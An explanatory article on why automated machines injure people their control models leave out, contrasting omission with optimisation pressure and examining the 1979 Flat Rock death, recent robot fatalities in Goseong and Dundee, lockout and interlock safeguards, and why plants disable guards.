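# People whom automated production and logistics systems fail to model, and the safety constraints that protect them

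## What it means for a person to be outside an automated system's model

Many machines now plan or carry out their own movements in factories, warehouses and mines and on public roads. Engineers prepare each machine for certain people doing certain things in certain places, but other people also turn up, such as a repairer, a cleaner or a pedestrian who crosses between junctions. If the machine's software has no record of such a person, or a wrong one, the machine carries on with its task as though the space were empty. Deaths of this kind go back to the 1970s. Safety engineers have long treated the problem as one of guarding machinery. Since the 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers have studied a related problem, the harm a system does to things left out of its instructions.

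In a hypothetical warehouse, a central planning program keeps a table that lists each square of the floor as shelf, robot or free. It uses this table and a list of customers' orders to pick the routes that bring the right shelves to the packing stations in the least time. A box falls off a shelf, and a technician steps onto the floor to fetch it. All the equipment is working, but the table has no category for people. It still lists her square as free because the square was free before she arrived and no robot has reported entering it. The shortest route for a loaded robot runs through that square.

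### Model, objective and planned envelope

The table is the planner's model, the set of facts about the world that it acts on. Engineers usually call this a "process model". In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2026) describes every controller, human or automatic, as using such a model to choose its actions and updating it with feedback from the thing it controls. In software, the model may be only a few variables. Accidents can follow when the model differs from the real state of the thing being controlled, either because it was wrong from the beginning or because the feedback was incorrect, missing or late. The warehouse table was wrong from the beginning because it has no category for people, and its feedback is missing because no sensor reports them.

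Leveson's account also explains how losses can occur without anything breaking. Software does not wear out as a valve does. Most losses that involve it, she argues, come from mistaken requirements. In these cases, the program does what its developers intended, but they assumed something false about how the system would operate or left one of its states unhandled.

A system that does not represent a person treats the space that person occupies as available. Squares in this table are labeled "free" by default until an entry replaces the label, without anyone checking that they are empty. The system's objective, the quantity its designers set it to maximize or minimize, is here the total travel time. A route through the technician's square therefore gets the same score as an equally long route around it, and the system chooses the route through her square if it is even one step shorter.

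The planned envelope is the range of places, times, people and behaviours the designers prepared the system to handle. The technician is outside the warehouse's envelope, though she is an employee doing her job. Time matters as much as place. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart after maintenance. According to Leveson, the company had configured the automatic control system for normal running, and it gave the operators little or no help during start-up, when they most needed it.

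The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers to determine the "limits" of a machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Misuse is foreseeable if it may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", which surely covers stepping over to pick up a box. The regulation also defines an operator broadly to include anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a manufacturer who planned only for the production shift would fall well short of these requirements.

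OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in its technical manual on industrial robots. They indicated that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, testing, set-up, adjustment and repair. The manual accordingly advises that if a robot stands under a ceiling lamp, the risk assessment should cover the person who changes the bulb. It also says that two identical robots need separate assessments, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

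### Four ways of being left out

Many machines have no way to detect people. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a typical industrial arm as a fairly simple device of motors and electronics that strictly executes the movements someone programmed when the production line was built, "with no regard for what might be in between". Such an arm has a model of a sort, which contains its own joint positions and perhaps the part in its gripper. A better program would not protect a person in its path, because the arm receives no signal about that person.

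Other systems detect people but resume when there is a sign that they have left, such as a closed gate, an unbroken light beam or a pressed restart button. These signs directly show only the state of the gate, beam or button, and the designer has inferred from that state that the person left. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker.

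A system may also detect a person but misread what it detects. It may class the person as a box or as sensor noise, or predict that someone walking will stand still. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article of August 2026, describes a hypothetical forklift with automatic emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the software fails to recognise a person, and the brake does not engage. The driver has to stop the truck, and no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. Misreading is harder to foresee than a failure to detect anything, because the same system may have recognised people correctly thousands of times before.

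Finally, a worker can be left out when a system that assigns tasks and sets their pace represents her mainly as a rate of output, such as items picked per hour. The model may also include her position to the nearest metre, but it omits her fatigue, her sore back and her need to stop. The Machinery Regulation's ergonomic rules touch on this by requiring manufacturers to avoid a work rate set by the machine and to allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina. A single target rate for everyone meets neither requirement. The resulting injury involves no collision and builds up over months, so it is harder to trace to the software than a blow from a robot arm.

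### Omission and optimisation pressure

All four, like the technician's case, are cases of omission, in which a fact about a person is missing or wrong. Omission by itself leads to harm only by coincidence. The shortest route happens to cross the square where the technician is standing, and her presence does not improve the plan.

Optimisation pressure causes a stronger failure, in which the system does better on its objective by using up a safety margin that the objective does not count. Suppose the robots in the invented warehouse have always left a metre of floor unused along one wall, and staff habitually step back into it. The objective gives no value to keeping that metre clear, so if routes through it save half a second a trip, a planner that searches widely enough will find them and send robots along the wall all day.

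*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and that a system optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. This thought experiment shows how the failure could arise, but not how often it does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) later gave the argument formal support by working out the conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete objective makes people's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

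A practical way to tell omission from optimisation pressure is to ask how the danger would change if the software became better at its task. If the software only omits the person, improvement has no consistent effect, since a faster route may pass closer to a technician or further away. Under optimisation pressure, improvement tends to increase the danger, because a stronger search finds more safety margins that it can reduce without penalty.

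Many industrial accidents involve only omission. An arm that repeats a fixed movement is not searching for anything. In OSHA's example of the cleaned reflector, the robot followed a preprogrammed path and gained nothing by hitting the worker. It would be wrong to say that the machine sacrificed a person to productivity, because it never calculated such a trade-off.

Leveson lists production pressure among the systemic causes of accidents, and OSHA warns that staff hurrying to restart a line can skip steps and fail to notice where their colleagues are. A plant manager who trims the time allowed for repairs also uses up a safety margin. An investigator therefore has to examine the machine's part in an accident separately from the organisation's, because the machine's part can be pure omission while the organisation's is closer to optimisation.

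Designers who want the software itself to respect a limit have two basic tools, penalties and hard constraints. A penalty lowers the software's score on its objective when an unwanted outcome occurs, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, however much that lowers the score. Amodei and colleagues first consider a penalty, in the form of negative reward for breaking a vase, but point out that it may not be feasible to list every possible "vase". They suggest that the designer should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints". Leveson goes further and defines safety as the enforcement of constraints on a system's behaviour, for instance that the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a given value.

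Both tools depend on the system's model. A rule that robots must stay two metres from every person has no effect if the warehouse's table lists no people, because every route satisfies it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) similarly notes that a system's model often lacks the information needed to avoid side effects in general, and that its designers may not have that information in advance either. This is a major reason for protections that work without the planner.

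### The basic protections and their order

Engineers prefer protective measures that depend less on human effort. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, ranks five measures from most to least preferred: eliminate the hazard, substitute something safer, add engineering controls such as barriers, change working practices, and issue protective equipment. The higher-ranked measures work "without significant human interaction", whereas the lower ones need constant effort from workers and their supervisors. The Machinery Regulation has a shorter list and makes the order binding. Manufacturers must first design hazards out or minimise them, then guard against those that remain, and only then inform and train users about the residual risk.

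Designers can often make a system safer by removing people's reasons to go near a hazard. The regulation asks manufacturers to put adjustment and maintenance points outside the danger zone. In the hypothetical warehouse, deeper shelves that do not drop boxes would have kept the technician off the floor. If a machine moves too slowly and weakly to injure anyone, it matters little whether its software accounts for people.

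The area that guards or sensors protect around a machine is called the safeguarded space. A fence keeps people out of this space whatever the robot's program contains, but somebody eventually has to go in.

A gate can have an interlock, a device that stops a machine, or keeps it stopped, while the gate is open. If a person could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the regulation also requires a lock that holds the gate shut until the danger has passed. If a component of the interlock is missing or fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Engineers call the condition that a system should enter when something goes wrong its safe state, and for a robot this is often standstill. But stopping is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box, and at Moerdijk an automatic shutdown that kept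 liquid out of the flare system also trapped the gas that was building up pressure.

An interlock also responds only to the gate, so if a colleague closes the gate behind a repairer, it no longer prevents a restart. Lockout addresses this by cutting the machine's energy and locking it off so that nobody can restart it during repair. In another of OSHA's examples, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch of a robot that a colleague was servicing, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. A lock on the switch would have prevented it. Lockout is hard to place in the ranking because the lock is physical but somebody has to remember to apply it, and OSHA lists lockout procedures among the administrative measures. It may still be the best protection available for a person who must work inside the fence. Some jobs, such as teaching a robot its movements, need the power on. In the manual mode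 used for teaching, the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and the worker holds a switch that stops it when released.

Presence sensors, such as light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners, signal that somebody is there, which is information the warehouse table lacked. They allow people and machines to share space that a fence would divide, but they protect people only in the areas they cover and only when they detect them correctly. Some newer detectors use machine learning, so the protective device can itself fail to recognize a person. The EU's rules for these detectors are changing. According to Social Europe, legislators agreed in May 2026 to remove machinery and its AI safety components from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write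 AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

Warnings and training come last because they do not change the machine and rely on the person to keep out of its way. A flashing light helps only someone who sees it and knows what it means. OSHA recommends using such devices together with other safeguards. Its checklist for inspectors includes whether employers have given awareness training to staff, such as cleaners and warehouse workers, who do not work with the robot but may pass its perimeter guarding.

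## Flat Rock, 1979: a worker killed inside an automated storage rack

In January 1979 a one-ton automated vehicle struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee, inside a storage rack at the company's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists his death as the first caused by a robot. The machine was a storage and retrieval system, much like the hypothetical warehouse with a technician on its floor, rather than a jointed arm like those on car assembly lines. Williams helped run it.

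### The rack and its vehicles

The plant kept its castings, metal parts formed in moulds, on high shelving. The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report on the trial, describes a five-storey machine with one-ton carts on rubber wheels. Mechanical arms on the carts put castings onto the shelves or took them off. Kiska's *Robot Firm Liable in Death* (1983), a newspaper report on the verdict, identifies the system's maker as Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton Industries, and Williams as one of its three operators.

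Litton's patents describe the company's rack designs in more detail. *Robot vehicle* (Loomer, 1983), a patent first filed in 1976, describes a rack with several tiers and a track along the front of each. A carriage runs along the track and stops in front of the right storage lane. A smaller vehicle then leaves the carriage, rolls under a pallet, lifts it and carries it out. Control logic in a cabinet on the carriage starts and stops the motors in sequence. The patent does not mention Flat Rock, and its lifting vehicle differs from the arms in the newspaper reports, so it is a guide to Litton's approach rather than a description of the machine that hit Williams.

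Another of Loomer's patents, *Automated warehouse vehicle position determining system*, describes how the vehicles determine their position. A photoelectric device on the transfer vehicle identifies each aisle by the pattern of reflectors beside it. Two more photoelectric devices align the vehicle precisely, and a sensor on the robot vehicle detects stored pallets. The patent's summary of the system does not include any device for detecting people.

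### Why Williams climbed in

The accounts agree that something was wrong with the system that day, but not on what it was. According to testimony reported in the Michigan Daily, the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on the shelves, and someone asked Williams to climb up and get parts himself. The family's lawyers also said that the machine had been working too slowly. Kiska's report gives only the lawyers' version, in which the robot was malfunctioning and too slow. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote instead that Williams entered the third level "to investigate a malfunction in the storage system". Later summaries tend to give only one cause. For example, the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* mentions only slowness, while Posch mentions only a problem with the inventory system.

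Wrong counts and slow retrieval could have been the same problem. If the inventory record lists a casting on a shelf that is empty, a vehicle makes a wasted trip and the part arrives late. It matters more whether the worker was fetching parts or investigating a fault. Investigating a fault is maintenance, and people doing maintenance expect to shut a machine down first. Someone who fetches a few castings by hand is filling in for the machine during production, and his colleagues may not think that job needs a shutdown. The trial testimony supports the fetching version. The appeal judges were giving the background to a dispute about money, which they could decide without establishing why he went into the rack.

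They also dated the accident to 26 January, but both newspaper reports from the trial and most later accounts give 25 January. The 25th is more likely because two news services reported it separately, though the difference does not affect the case.

### What the machine registered

This reconstruction is based on the patents and the accident reports, though the controls at Flat Rock may have differed in detail. The system had an order for a casting and an inventory record of its shelf. It sent a vehicle along the third level towards that shelf. The vehicle checked its position against fixed marks and stopped at the right one, and its arm moved to handle the load. Each step depended on facts about the stock or the vehicle. Williams's arrival changed none of these facts, so the motors received the same commands as they would have in an empty rack. The vehicle came from behind him, and part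 of its arm hit his head. According to Kiska's report, it worked silently, so he probably had no warning.

After the collision, the machine kept operating for about 30 minutes while Williams lay dead, until other workers grew concerned that he was missing and found him. This half hour is the strongest evidence that the system could not detect a person at all. A bumper switch, or a cut-out that responds to unexpected resistance, would have stopped the vehicle on impact even if the software had no category for people, but apparently no such device operated.

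The lockout could have stopped the machine from outside its program, but Litton later alleged that it was off when Williams went in.

The movement that killed Williams may have been entirely normal. The Michigan Supreme Court's main opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) describes the machine that struck him as "malfunctioning", but the faults that came up at the trial would not have made the arm swing out. A wrong count may send a vehicle on a needless trip, and a slow vehicle just takes longer to make its trips.

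### How a fault brings people into an empty space

While such a rack works properly, nobody has a reason to be inside it, because the vehicles do the carrying and the inventory record shows what is on the shelves. A fault in either can give someone a reason to climb in. At Flat Rock the system needed a person's help but had not broken down completely, so its vehicles were still moving when Williams reached the third level.

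This makes it risky to treat a machine fault and a person in the rack as unrelated events. Suppose, with invented figures, that faults and entries into the rack each occur on one shift in a hundred. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one shift in 10,000. If people enter only because of faults, and someone enters for every fault, they coincide on one shift in a hundred, a hundred times as often. A designer's assumption that the rack is empty is therefore most likely to be wrong when the equipment is already behaving unexpectedly.

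Other early deaths began in a similar way. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, was trying to fix a robotic arm. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Posch recounts that Urada climbed over it and then accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail, instead of using its interlocked gate, to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot crushed him in a spot he had apparently considered safe. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

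Urada and the die-casting operator went around a barrier that would have protected them. None of the accounts of Flat Rock mentions a barrier, and according to trial testimony, Williams was doing what he had been asked to do. All three needed to go inside the machine's work area, and workers still need to do so with newer machines. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor, asked for a restart to check the repair, and died during the third cycle.

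### Litton, Ford and the question of blame

Williams's widow, Sandra, sued Litton's division and three other companies on behalf of his estate, but not Ford. Michigan's workers' compensation law shields employers from most such claims. In discussing a later robot death in the state, the legal information website FindLaw explains that employers are generally liable for a worker's death only if the act was intentional, not if it was negligent, while the makers and installers of the machinery can face ordinary product liability claims. The trial therefore focused on the rack's design, although sending Williams into it was the plant's decision.

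The estate claimed that Litton had been negligent in designing, manufacturing and supplying the system, and that it had failed to warn Williams of the foreseeable dangers of working in the storage area. It also claimed breach of warranty and strict liability. Its lawyers argued that the robot should have had devices to warn workers that it was running. Joan Lovell, one of the lawyers, said that if Litton did not want people up there while the robot was moving, "they should have installed safety devices".

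In August 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours, found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty, and awarded $10 million. Kiska reported that this was thought to be the largest personal injury award in Michigan's history. A Litton spokesman said that the equipment "was not at fault" and that the sum was excessive. Litton then settled for less, without admitting negligence or accepting that the verdict was right.

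Litton blamed Ford for the accident. It said Ford had agreed that employees would be well trained and would not enter the storage area unless the lockout was on. Litton alleged that Ford then failed to send Williams to Litton's training and let him enter with the lockout off. Litton therefore sought indemnity from Ford, meaning reimbursement for what it had paid the family.

The estate wanted protection built into the machine, while Litton relied on the conduct of the people around it. Litton's position has some force, because a manufacturer does not run its customer's plant and a lockout would have protected Williams far better than a buzzer. But the agreement Litton described also counts against it, because a company that asks for a rule about people entering a storage area must have expected people to enter. The machine received no input about Williams, but Litton had planned for someone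 like him to enter, provided that he was trained and the system was off. The machine apparently had no way to check either condition. An interlock at the entrance to the rack would at least have enforced the shutdown.

The courts never ruled on that argument. In 1984, Ford asked for judgment without a trial on the indemnity claim. The trial judge refused, the Court of Appeals reversed that decision in December 1987, and the Michigan Supreme Court sided with Ford on 28 December 1989. Levin wrote that a company in Litton's position can recover from an injured worker's employer only if the employer expressly agreed in a contract to indemnify it, or if the company did nothing wrong itself and is liable only because the law makes it answer for somebody else. Neither condition was met, because Ford had made no express promise to pay and the estate had accused Litton of active negligence.

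Litton argued that Ford's commitments on training and entry implied such a promise. Levin replied that agreeing to do something is different from agreeing to bear the cost if it is not done, especially when both companies know that a statute has removed the employer's liability for injuries. Litton also asked the court to change the law so that the two companies' fault could be compared, but Levin left that to the legislature. Two justices joined his opinion, and three agreed only with the result.

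The court therefore ruled only on indemnity. It did not decide whether the rack was safely designed, whether Ford had broken its promises or whether the lockout was off. The only finding on Litton's conduct is the jury's verdict, which Litton never accepted. A ruling from the Michigan Courts (2022) still cites the case for the principle that, without an express contract, only a party "free of negligence or fault" can claim indemnity.

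### Pressure for output

The accident is easily retold as the story of a machine that maximised efficiency and treated a man as an obstacle, and the family's lawyers encouraged a similar reading. Paul Rosen told reporters that the question was "Who serves who?" and warned against a return to the industrial revolution's idea that people are expendable. Lovell said that human beings were more important than production.

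There is some evidence of pressure for output among the people at the plant. The lawyers said that the machine was too slow, and according to the testimony someone asked Williams to get the parts by hand. Judging by how lockouts work, switching this one on would presumably have halted retrieval in at least part of the rack, which was a reason to leave it off. None of the accounts names the person who sent Williams up, or reports that anyone considered stopping the vehicles and decided against it. He may have gone in with the system running because of a deadline, or because nobody thought about stopping it.

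There is no evidence that the machine optimised anything. The controls in Loomer's patent carry out a sequence of motor commands, and neither the newspaper reports nor the court opinions describe software at Flat Rock that compared routes or searched for quicker ones. Even if the system did choose among routes, hitting Williams did not improve its performance. The lawyers themselves said the machine's problem was that it was slow, so it had not reduced a safety margin to save time.

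A better version of the same machine could have been safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Accurate stock counts might have kept Williams on the ground that day. Faster vehicles might have done the same by delivering the parts on time, but they would also have hit harder and left anyone who climbed in for another reason less time to get clear.

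## Dundee and Goseong, 2023 to 2026: robots that moved with a worker in reach

Factory robots now usually have protections that the rack at Flat Rock apparently lacked, such as fences with interlocked gates and sensors that stop the arm. Robots still killed three men between 2023 and 2026, two in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea, and one in Dundee, Michigan. Each man was within the robot's reach because somebody was testing or repairing it. The evidence is uneven, but it suggests that each machine moved in response to a signal about something other than the man.

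### A box in the installer's hands

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a plant in Goseong gripped a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), he worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot was one of two that packed bell peppers and other vegetables for export at the plant.

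In early press coverage, the Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* reported that the robot seemed to have malfunctioned and "identified the man as a box", relaying what police had told the news agency Yonhap. A Telegraph headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 3326* (2023), said the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables.

Police soon contradicted this. Kang Jin-gi, who heads investigations at the local station, told reporters that the robot had no advanced AI and was "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". A second official, who spoke anonymously, said, "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," and explained that the robot's sensors detect boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had moved near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably set off the arms.

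Each explanation of the man's death calls for a different repair. If the software had sorted objects into people and boxes and put him in the wrong group, engineers could try to train it better. If a sensor built only for boxes had reacted to his body, a more precise sensor would help. On the official's account, the sensor correctly detected the box in front of it. The software had no category for people, so it could not confuse a person with a box. Better box detection would not have protected him and might even have made the arms respond to his box more reliably.

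His job added to the danger. The Korea Times reported that he was inspecting the robot's sensors, and an obvious way to test a box sensor is to hold a box in front of it. The official did not explain why the man was carrying a box, but if he was testing the sensor this way, he gave the machine the same input that starts a lift in normal production. A designer who expects such tests can provide a mode that shows the sensor's reading while the arms have no power. Neither official explained why the arms could move with an inspector beside them, and the police were still looking for technical defects and safety problems when they gave this account.

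### The washer at Dundee

On 7 April 2025 Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old tradesman, was repairing an industrial washer at an engine plant in Dundee owned by the carmaker Stellantis. The plant was changing over to a new four-cylinder engine. A robotic arm on an overhead gantry brings engine parts to the washer. Two colleagues left Adams working alone while they took a break. A few minutes later one of them came back and found the arm pinning him to a conveyor. They called an ambulance, and an electrician to raise the arm. Adams died in hospital. Most of these details come from court papers obtained by The Detroit News and relayed in *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, an August 2026 article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti.

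Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, is suing. She alleges that the area lacked proper guards and safe working procedures, and that someone had electronically bypassed a safety interlock on the washer. She says this let Adams access the washer while the equipment around it, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. The family's lawyer told The Detroit News that there is no evidence that Adams himself bypassed the interlock.

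The washer's supplier, Fives Cinetic, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used safe working procedures. Litton made much the same defence against Ford. ClubAlfa's *Corporate safety mantras fail*, an article on a car news site, attributes a similar argument to "plant attorneys", that nobody would have died if the safety protocols had not been purposefully defeated. The article may have misattributed the supplier's reply, or Stellantis may have been trying to shift responsibility to whoever bypassed the interlock. Publicly, a Stellantis spokesperson has said only that safety is "at the forefront of every decision we make" and that the company regularly reviews its standards. Earlier in 2026, the company's lawyers asked a judge to dismiss the suit. The judge refused without deciding any of the allegations, so the case continues.

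Michigan's workplace safety regulator, MIOSHA, has not published any findings. In July 2026, more than 15 months after the death, its spokesperson said only that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026). The site is partisan and campaigns over the case, but Novosti also described the inquiry as unfinished a few weeks later. No public authority has yet established whether anyone bypassed the interlock or, if so, who did it and on whose instructions.

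Even if the allegation is true, it does not explain why the gantry started, because bypassing an interlock removes a protection but does not make a machine move. A Fives Cinetic programmer who had worked with Adams told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that such gantries run only when their safety conditions are met. He guessed that during the repair this one may have received a signal that the washer was ready, meaning that it held no parts. In production, the gantry should fetch the next part when the washer is empty, but during a repair the washer may be empty because a mechanic is working on it.

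This is speculation from someone whose employer is a party to the dispute. According to the court papers, a worker had also reported, two days before the accident, that the robotic system moved while in a test mode. If that report was accurate, the gantry may have had a control fault unrelated to the interlock, and the plant had some warning of it.

### Goseong, September 2026

Shortly before noon on 21 September 2026, a robot that stacks finished products on pallets crushed a contractor's employee in his forties at a food plant in Goseong. The plant belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the Korean food company Ottogi. The man had surgery for a spinal fracture and died four days later. Ottogi said he had developed sepsis and acute kidney failure during treatment.

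NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) summarises a disclosure that Ottogi filed a week after the accident. According to the disclosure, two workers entered the robot's area to look into a fault. When they had finished, one came out, believed the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and caught the second man between its arm and a pallet. Police gave the daily newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) a similar account, but they called it a presumption and said he was caught between the arm and the floor.

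이 (2026) reported the company's other account in the same newspaper, in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*. Ottogi said that a problem arose during a test of the stacking robot, and workers stopped the robot and dealt with it. The staff were then moved out of the work area and the robot was restarted, but nobody had noticed that one man was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet.

The accounts can be reconciled, since the man may have helped with the inspection and then stayed behind to tidy up, but they differ over whose mistake it was. In the disclosure, a colleague made a wrong assumption about the man. In the other version, somebody organised a clearance of the area that missed a person, which looks more like a failure of supervision. The difference may matter legally, because the police are investigating both the colleague and the employer, but it matters less for the design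 of the machine. In both versions, somebody outside believed the area was empty, and the robot's controls accepted a reset without checking that it was.

Later findings point to organisational failings. On 30 September, 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, for the regional broadcaster KNN, that labour ministry investigators had found that nobody had applied the lockout devices and warning tags required for robot repair and inspection. The ministry also found that the dead man normally drove a forklift, a job unrelated to robot maintenance. Investigators were still trying to establish how he came to be assigned to the inspection and whether a supervisor was present.

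### A closed gate and an empty cell

Engineers call a robot's fenced area a cell. In a simple cell with one gate, the controls might let the robot start when the gate is closed, no fault is active and somebody has pressed the reset button outside. The controls treat the cell as clear when these conditions are met, without detecting whether anyone is inside.

When only one person has entered the cell, a reset from outside the fence is fairly good evidence that the cell is empty, because whoever pressed the button cannot also be inside. But if two technicians go in and one comes out, closes the gate and presses the button, the controls receive the same signals as they would from an empty cell. Sending a second worker to help with a repair therefore makes the reset unreliable, even though it seems the more careful choice. The reports on the Ottogi plant do not describe its gate, but its reset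 button had this weakness.

The inference can also fail when machines share a space. Courthouse News reported on a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, whose colleagues found her with severe head injuries on a production line divided into numbered sections. According to her husband's complaint, a robot from section 130 entered section 140, where it should never have been, and tried to load a part into a fixture that already held one. If so, stopping the machinery in one section would not have made that section safe. Stewart-Adams's claim about Dundee similarly involves a man working on one machine when a different machine moved.

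### Closing the gap

The oldest remedy is a personal lock. Each worker who goes in fastens a padlock to the switch that cuts off the machine's energy, and keeps the only key. Nobody can restore power until the last padlock is off, and the number of padlocks shows how many people are inside, which the gate cannot show. For this reason, OSHA's rules for group lockout in the United States require a separate lock or tag for each authorised worker. If both men at the Ottogi plant had applied one, the colleague who came out could not have started the robot by pressing reset.

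Personal locks work only if everyone has one and uses it. A forklift driver called over to help may have no padlock or training, and may not know he needs them. If the maintenance worker beside him applies a single lock and removes it on the way out, the lock count is wrong again, because the driver may still be inside. Jobs that need the power on, such as the fatal sensor check of 2018, can't be done under lock and need the slow manual mode instead.

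The reset button should also be outside the fence, out of reach from inside, and in a place with a view of the whole cell. The EU's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that an operator at each control position be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or else that the controls prevent a start while somebody is there. But a view that was clear at installation may be blocked as a stacking robot fills its pallets, and a man bending over the products on one of them may be invisible from the button. Some cells therefore have a second button at the back. A worker must walk in and press it, then leave and press the outer one within a set time, which forces somebody to look at the hidden part of the floor.

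Presence sensors inside the cell check directly for people, so the system no longer has to infer whether anyone is inside. A laser scanner or pressure mat that covers the floor can hold the robot stopped while anyone is there, even if the gate is closed and someone has pressed the reset button. The cell counts as occupied until a sensor shows that it is empty, which reverses the hypothetical warehouse's default. But a scanner that sweeps the floor at ankle height can miss a man who has climbed onto a pallet, and a mat does not detect someone leaning in over a conveyor. If the robot keeps running until somebody approaches, the sensor must also detect them early enough for the arm to stop, which is why robot standards set separation distances.

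Under a ban on automatic restart, closing a gate or clearing a light beam allows a machine to be started, but starting it takes a separate, deliberate action. In OSHA's example of the cleaned reflector, this rule would have kept the robot still. It might also have saved Adams, if the programmer's guess is right and a "ready" signal was enough to restart the gantry. It would not have helped at the Ottogi plant, where the restart was deliberate. The 2023 accident in Goseong may not have involved a restart at all, since the arms apparently responded to a box as they did all day.

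Plants therefore need to combine these measures, and the most useful combinations use measures that fail for different reasons. If somebody forgets a lock, for example, a scanner can still detect a worker within its range, and the lock can protect workers the scanner does not reach. Combining two methods that both rely on a colleague remembering who went in adds much less protection.

### Why people defeat guards

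All of these protections depend on the plant leaving them in working order. Whether anyone disabled one at Dundee is still in dispute, but the facts are clear in a British court case. On 14 April 2017, a robotic packing arm crushed Andrew Tibbott, 48, at Deco-Pak, a garden supplies company in West Yorkshire, after he tried to clean a sensor on an automated bagging line. The line came with safety fencing and a system that cut the power if anyone stepped inside. According to *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, a statement from the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales, these protections were deliberately disabled or bypassed within weeks of the line's installation in early 2015. The company ignored repeated warnings from the machine's suppliers. A jury convicted Deco-Pak of corporate manslaughter in 2022, and after a retrial in 2023 its owner, Michael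 Hall, received a five-year prison sentence for gross negligence manslaughter.

Prosecutors did not give a motive, but guards that somebody disables within weeks were probably getting in the way of the work from the beginning. Disuse after ten years could also mean that the guards had worn out or been forgotten.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that dust or a badly placed box triggers a cell's light curtain 12 times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop takes three minutes to clear. The line loses 36 minutes, or 7.5 per cent of the shift. Over 250 shifts this comes to 150 hours and 3,000 stops, of which perhaps three protected someone. The people running the line see the light curtain as a device that breaks down 12 times a shift. Switching it off saves time immediately, while the accident that results may not come for years. At Deco-Pak it took about two years, and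 people could have taken each month without an accident as evidence that the line was safe without its guards. Developers of automated cars face a related temptation when false alarms make a vehicle brake.

False stops create danger even when every guard and interlock is intact. Each one gives somebody a reason to enter the cell or press reset, and a worker who has pressed reset thousands of times with nobody inside is likely to look less carefully before the next restart.

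Maintenance staff have a different reason to defeat a guard. An interlock designed for production cuts the power when the gate opens, but some faults show only while the machine is moving. If the manufacturer did not plan for repair and provided no safe way to watch the machine run, the repairer must either leave the fault unsolved or bypass the interlock. Few people will leave it unsolved for long when the line is idle and a manager is waiting.

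Penalties do not always outweigh these incentives. If the imaginary line earns $1,000 an hour, the false stops cost $150,000 a year. After Antonio Gaston died at a Stellantis plant in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, OSHA found a serious machine-guarding violation and fined the company about $16,000. Stellantis contested the fine and, Novosti reported, settled for about $11,000. The Deco-Pak sentences were far heavier, but they came six years after the death and eight years after the bypass.

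Inspection data show that some plants still lack basic guards, but they don't show why. In 2026 South Korea's labour ministry inspected nine plants of Ourhome, a food service company, after machines had killed two workers at one of them within 14 months. According to The Korea Times' *92 safety, labor violations found at food service firm Ourhome* (2026), inspectors found 53 industrial safety violations. The company had failed to install covers or fences on some tofu-making and food-mixing processes, and six of the nine plants had skipped or delayed special training for conveyor workers. The ministry chose these plants because people had died, so the figures cannot represent the whole industry. They also concern guards that the company never installed, which is a different problem from staff disabling guards.

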